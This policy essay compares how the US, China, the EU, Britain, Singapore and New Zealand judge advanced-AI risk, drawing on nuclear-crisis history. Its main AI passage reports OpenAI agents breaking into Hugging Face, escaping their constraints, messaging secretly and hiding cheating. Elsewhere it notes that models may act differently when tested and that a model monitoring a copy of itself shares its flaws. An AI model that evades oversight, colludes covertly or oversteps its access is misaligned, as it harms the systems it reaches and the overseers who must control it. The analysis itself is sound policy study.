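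Crisis communication depends less on the technology. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear explosion. Two governments could make the same promise about an AI system that attacks foreign computers without orders. Such warnings would have to reach the people who can switch the system off, who may work for a company. The crew of the submarine B-59 apparently never received the warning meant for them. Leaders using a hotline also need to know what happened. Kennedy could find out within hours that one of his aircraft had strayed over Siberia, but a government might need weeks to discover whether an AI system acted by itself, malfunctioned or followed a hacker's instructions.

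The study of accidents may be the most useful part of nuclear expertise, because much of it is about organisations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, as it climbed a fence, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. Sagan found that safety devices can cause accidents, and that military organisations were inclined to explain close calls away instead of learning from them.

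He also warned against relying on several safeguards that might fail together. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000. But if one in ten of the first safeguard's failures has a cause that also disables the second, both will fail about once in 900. The same problem arises when a company uses one copy of an AI model to supervise another, since both copies share any flaws in the model. A nuclear specialist who doesn't know how the model works could still usefully ask whether both copies might fail for the same reason.

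That specialist would be less help in estimating how likely the model is to fail. Engineers can test a warhead's switches and expect them to behave the same way in an aircraft, but an AI system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Its developers may also replace it within months, before anyone has gathered a useful record of its faults.

Deterrence is the part of nuclear strategy that transfers worst to AI. It works by threatening an identifiable enemy who can choose not to attack. The threat might restrain a government tempted to use AI against a rival, but it does nothing about a system that its own developers can't control, because no government chose that outcome. The habit of restraint with nuclear weapons is also a poor model. Leaders could refuse to use the bomb in Korea or Vietnam because everyone would have recognised its use, and because they didn't have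 to give up any everyday use of it. Companies and governments use AI all the time, so a strategist who recommends a similar taboo would first have to say which uses it should forbid.

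## How have governments judged the risks of advanced AI so far?

Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so we can assess governments' judgment only by how they reach decisions, as Neustadt and Fineberg did for President Ford. Public evidence can show whether leaders sought competent advice, whether their statements about the danger fitted the evidence at the time, and whether they changed course after something went wrong. A government could do all three and still choose not to restrain AI.

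These tests are rougher than the ones historians can apply to the Cuban missile crisis, because we have no recordings of recent meetings and leaders often have reasons to say things they don't believe. A president who worries about AI in private might still dismiss the danger in public to reassure investors or to look strong before a summit.

### Three reasons not to restrain AI

A government may decline to restrain AI because it thinks the risk is small, because it cares more about the benefits it would lose, or because it fears that a rival will get ahead. An inequality shows how each reason enters the decision. Restraint is worthwhile if

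fall in the chance of catastrophe × size of the loss > benefits given up + expected cost of a rival's gains

In the invented example below, a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm. Restraint would cut its chance from 2% to 1%, which avoids 10 units of expected harm. Each other row changes one figure.

| Government | Harm avoided | Benefits given up | Cost of a rival's gains | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
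| Starting case | 10 | 4 | 3 | Restrain AI |
| Thinks restraint would cut the risk by only half as much | 5 | 4 | 3 | Don't restrain |
| Puts twice the value on the benefits | 10 | 8 | 3 | Don't restrain |
| Fears the rival more | 10 | 4 | 7 | Don't restrain |

The last three governments make the same choice, so we can't tell why from the choice alone. Asking what would change their minds is more useful. A government that thinks the risk is small should respond to alarming new evidence. One that puts growth first should accept safeguards that barely slow growth, and one that fears a rival should want limits that both sides can check.

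### The American reporting rule and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes it as the only binding federal regulation specifically on the development of the most advanced AI. A company that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government, explain how it would limit the hazards, and report what happened when testers tried to make the model do harm. The tests were meant to reveal whether a model could, for example, help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or copy itself. But the order didn't require any particular test, so a company that didn't test for a dangerous ability had no results to report on it.

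Biden and his aides spent months consulting company heads, researchers and critics of the industry. A film may also have influenced his view, as one did Reagan's. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Biden also wanted to stay ahead of China, and had restricted exports of advanced chips to it since 2022. He evidently thought the United States could ask its companies for safety reports without losing its lead.

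Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. His party had promised this in its platform six months earlier, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". These arguments concern values and competition more than the size of the danger.

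The repeal was decided badly, because Trump committed himself to it before his administration could examine whether the reports were useful. The immediate loss was small, since few if any models had yet passed the threshold, but nothing replaced the order. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking David Sacks, his AI adviser, to prepare a single federal law in their place. Companies reasonably complain about having to obey many different state laws. But the administration attacked the existing rules before it had a substitute, and Congress had still not passed a broad AI law by October 2026.

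### After AI agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026) reports that the breach was the first in a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints. The agents had violated instructions, communicated secretly through message boards and covered up cheating.

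People who accept these facts disagree about what they mean. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers who say they have no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The writers have spent their careers questioning predictions of environmental catastrophe and think that new risks usually resemble old ones. But they also say that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Their argument gives a leader grounds to doubt that AI will take over the world, but not to ignore the break-in, because Hugging Face suffered the same harm whether or not the agents acted by choice.

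Trump went much further than these sceptics. In September he telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that Trump told the audience AI would not take over the world and "the whole thing is a hoax". He suggested that political opponents or China might be behind the criticism. Yet the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, were among those calling for slower progress, though they stood to lose money from it.

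Calling the danger from AI a hoax was the American government's clearest failure on the second test. A president can reasonably think the danger is small, as most superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, but calling it a hoax implies that nobody who understands AI sincerely fears it.

The US government's actions changed more than its language did. On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal and external reviews of their work. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Seven companies had made similar promises about testing to Biden in July 2023, so the accord mostly returned the country to where it was three years earlier, before any of the break-ins.

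Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the task force will review how the government learns about breaches and hacks, and how it could respond better under existing law. This is a sensible reaction to the incidents. If the deadline runs from the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027, more than six months after the Hugging Face breach.

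### Who advises the president?

Clayton has been a corporate lawyer, a financial regulator and a federal prosecutor. He helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, but he has never worked in the technology industry. This need not matter, since someone practised at questioning experts may run a review better than a specialist who has already picked a side. The government also has technical staff to draw on, including those at a Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. Biden founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's officials renamed it.

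More worryingly, Clayton had publicly reached some of his conclusions before the review began. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September he had rejected calls for a pause because other countries would continue to develop AI. He also said Trump had insisted the task force keep the United States first. If Clayton behaves like the Danish councillors who had to justify their answers, he may use the evidence to defend those conclusions.

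The other members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump also named the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the government's personnel office. He said the force would deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Independent scientists could take part through some of these groups, but he gave them no separate role.

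Trump hears more than one opinion. Huang, whose company sells chips to the leading developers, was still advising him in October. So was Sacks, who had stepped down as AI adviser to co-chair the president's council on science and technology. Sacks backed the companies' warnings and the idea of slowing down, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company can slow down by itself, as he says, but it may then lose customers and staff to its competitors, which is why the companies wanted the government to make everyone slow down together.

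### Does fear of China explain American policy?

On 8 November, five days after his party lost both houses of Congress, Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and said he would work with the Democrats on AI safety, but would not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. When the interviewer mentioned that people in the industry saw a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity, he answered that China would get the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable and less real than people claimed. This was a clear change from September. The incidents may have persuaded him, or he may have been responding to the election, since voters were pressing politicians to slow AI down.

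Trump's answer combines a low estimate of the risk with fear of a rival. He has also offered the third reason. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" and said it had brought extraordinary prosperity. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", although he added that the country had to manage the technology's "bad elements" carefully.

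Trump was not eager for limits that bound both countries, as he should have been if fear of China were his main reason. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that, before meeting President Xi Jinping in September, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He may have expected China to cheat, or thought that equal limits would cost the United States its lead. But a leader who put the danger at 10% would probably have explored shared limits anyway, so his low estimate of the risk seems to matter at least as much as his fear of China.

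Trump also told CBS that China had no guardrails, which is untrue. Since August 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. These rules deal mainly with political content and social order, so he could fairly have said they do little to prevent a catastrophe. His interviewer objected that China had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump replied that whatever Xi says there is law. Soviet leaders were also wrong about their rival when they expanded their biological weapons programme.

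Clayton argues more carefully that coming second would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would help the country deal with them. This is plausible if the main danger is a hostile government with better AI, but much weaker if the danger is AI that its own developers can't control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from one of the top companies in the leading country.

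Trump's preferred safeguard is criminal law. He told CBS that the Justice Department could manage the risk, and that he had advised the head of one large AI company to get ready for prison. The threat of prison may make executives more careful, but prosecutors act after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no courts to try anyone. Prosecutors also usually have to show that somebody intended the harm or was reckless, which is difficult when an AI agent does something nobody asked for.

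### China's case for control and cooperation

Chinese leaders have spoken about the danger more consistently. China's proposal for global governance called for AI to remain under human control, and a few weeks later, in November 2023, China signed the declaration at Britain's AI summit, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that the country needed systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Official guidance that September discussed the possibility of AI escaping human control. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

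These statements fit the evidence well, and Chinese leaders have access to good advice. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned about extreme risks from AI, is among the country's most honoured scientists. But nobody outside the government can tell how much such advice influences decisions or whether any top leaders argue against it.

China's reasons for developing AI quickly are also about values. Xi presents the technology as a source of growth that poorer countries should share. He told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and he urged other countries to use open-source AI. That could spread the benefits widely, but it also makes AI harder to control, because a company can't take back a model's published files if somebody later discovers a dangerous ability.

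Rivalry would explain Xi's words equally well. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. A country that is behind gains from international rules that slow the leading country, and from free models that weaken that country's companies. Xi might therefore ask for cooperation whether or not he feared a catastrophe. Stronger evidence that he fears one would be a precaution that put China at a disadvantage, such as delaying one of its best models.

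### Keeping humans in command of weapons

The United States and China have agreed most easily on limits that require them to give up the least. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway. They agreed on this position before either was known to have violated it, which is rarer than responding to an accident.

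Trump and Xi went further two years later. Bessent said they had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without a human involved, and that competition would not affect this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. The new promise covers many more decisions than the one about nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form because it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

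Neither promise specifies how much the human has to do, so an officer who approved every machine recommendation within seconds would satisfy the wording of both. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders might start relying on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. Stanislav Petrov was useful in 1983 because he doubted the warning system's alert, and a government that wants the same protection has to give its officers the time and authority to doubt.

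The Super Intelligence Dialogue, which Washington and Beijing announced after the September summit, may prove more useful. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that he hoped this would prevent misunderstandings. Like the hotline of 1963, the channel is a response to trouble, since it came about two months after the Hugging Face breach, but no AI incident had yet caused a crisis between the two countries.

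### The European Union and Britain

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The independent experts who drafted the code explaining how to comply included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and a prominent commentator on catastrophic risk.

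The EU also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission said that the technical standards were late and that European companies needed simpler rules to compete. Critics saw this as a retreat. The delay matters little for catastrophic risk, because these duties mostly protect people from unfair decisions and faulty products, and the rules for the most powerful models stayed in force. The EU postponed the duties much more because it weighed the costs and benefits differently than because it thought the danger was lower.

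Britain has done best at getting expert advice. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the 2023 summit and set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading companies and universities. The institute examines many of the most advanced models, some before release, by agreement with their developers. Sunak declined to legislate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". That is a reasonable argument for studying AI before regulating it, but it gets weaker with each year of study.

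Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. British newspapers reported early in 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to avoid a clash with the Trump administration. If so, the delay came partly from Britain's dependence on a stronger ally and is poor evidence of how ministers judge the risk.

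### Singapore and New Zealand

Singapore has about six million people and no company that rivals the leading AI developers. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research when their governments were barely discussing the subject. In January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it published voluntary guidance advising organisations that use AI agents to restrict what an agent can reach and to make particular people responsible for it. The guidance shows that officials in a small country could foresee this kind of danger, although it could not have prevented the breach.

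New Zealand paid little attention to catastrophic risks from AI, even though it had responded unusually well to COVID-19 and had little prospect of winning an AI race. It published its first national AI strategy in July 2025, later than almost every other rich country. The government feared that slow adoption would hold back productivity, so the strategy concentrated on persuading businesses to adopt AI and relied on existing laws to deal with harm.

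### What other officials think

Heads of government aren't typical of all officeholders. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most wanted the government to regulate it, and by the second survey so did most Republicans. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political division.

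In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, more than half of American adults, and more than half of AI experts, also worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their median estimate on one question was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

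These surveys can't show whether officials think catastrophe more or less likely than researchers do, because they asked different questions. But they make it harder to explain Trump's position as the usual view of people in office. Some members of Congress take nearly the opposite view. After the head of AI at Meta warned in November 2026 that humanity could lose control of the technology, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Ansari and her allies may be bold partly because of their own position, since they don't have to answer for the economy or the armed forces.

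### Players in leaders' roles

A role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising is another source of evidence on how people make such decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. A game typically had four teams, two playing governments, such as the United States and China, and two playing technology companies. In each turn, a team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort without seeing the others' choices, and it could keep some decisions secret. The most advanced technology in the game was AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

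In these games, the teams usually raced each other. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Players formed blocs along national lines and stole each other's secrets. In many games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. Players made agreements to slow down, but they struggled to trust one another and often deceived each other. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

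The race is weak evidence because the designers built it into the game. They also ran the sessions, decided what happened when players took unusual actions, and wrote the paper. They had filled in a record for only 17 of the games (40%), so they relied heavily on memory. The players were not heads of government. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and 22 of the other 38 involved courses, academics or student groups. People may also take more risks in a game than when real lives are at stake.

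The players knew more about AI than most politicians do. At least 39 games included somebody with expert knowledge, and the exercise was partly meant to teach people about catastrophic risk. If such players race and deceive one another, better information alone probably won't stop leaders from doing so. The three people who ran the games became more worried about war between the great powers. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement protected other states' independence and so made losing less harmful.

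### Have powerful states judged worse?

The table grades each government on the three tests. The grades are provisional because almost all the evidence comes from public statements and published policies.

| Government | Competent advice | Statements about the danger | Response to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States under Biden | Good | Good | No comparable incident |
| United States under Trump | Mixed | Poor in September 2026, better by November | Some, but nothing binding |
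| China | Probably good, but hidden | Good | Agreed to an alert channel |
| European Union | Good | Good | Too early to tell |
| Britain | Very good | Good | Still no law for the most powerful models |
| Singapore | Good | Good | Issued guidance before the breach |
| New Zealand | Unclear | Says little about catastrophe | Unclear |

Who holds office, and which advisers they trust, seems to affect a government's statements about AI risk more than the state's power does. The United States, the most powerful state, has the worst grade for its statements, but its power can't be the main reason. It was about as powerful in 2023 as in 2026, yet its government described the danger sensibly under one president and badly under the next. The difference between Singapore and New Zealand doesn't fit a simple rule about power either.

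Measuring restraint instead of judgement would make the powerful states look worse than they deserve. The United States and China host most of the leading developers, so only they would give up much by slowing them down. A small country loses little by demanding caution from foreign companies. A national stake can change a government's position. In November 2023, three members of the European Union, France, Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for the most general AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that hoped to compete with the Americans.

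Governments that host AI developers can still restrain them, however. California is home to most of the leading American companies and earns a lot of tax from them. In September 2025 it passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, although its governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. California has as much money at stake as Washington does, or more for its size, but it isn't responsible for keeping the country ahead of China's armed forces. This suggests that rivalry between countries discourages restraint more than money does, though California is only one case and its law is fairly mild.

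A fair comparison would need several states that host leading developers and differ in power. At present only two states host them, and one makes its decisions in secret.
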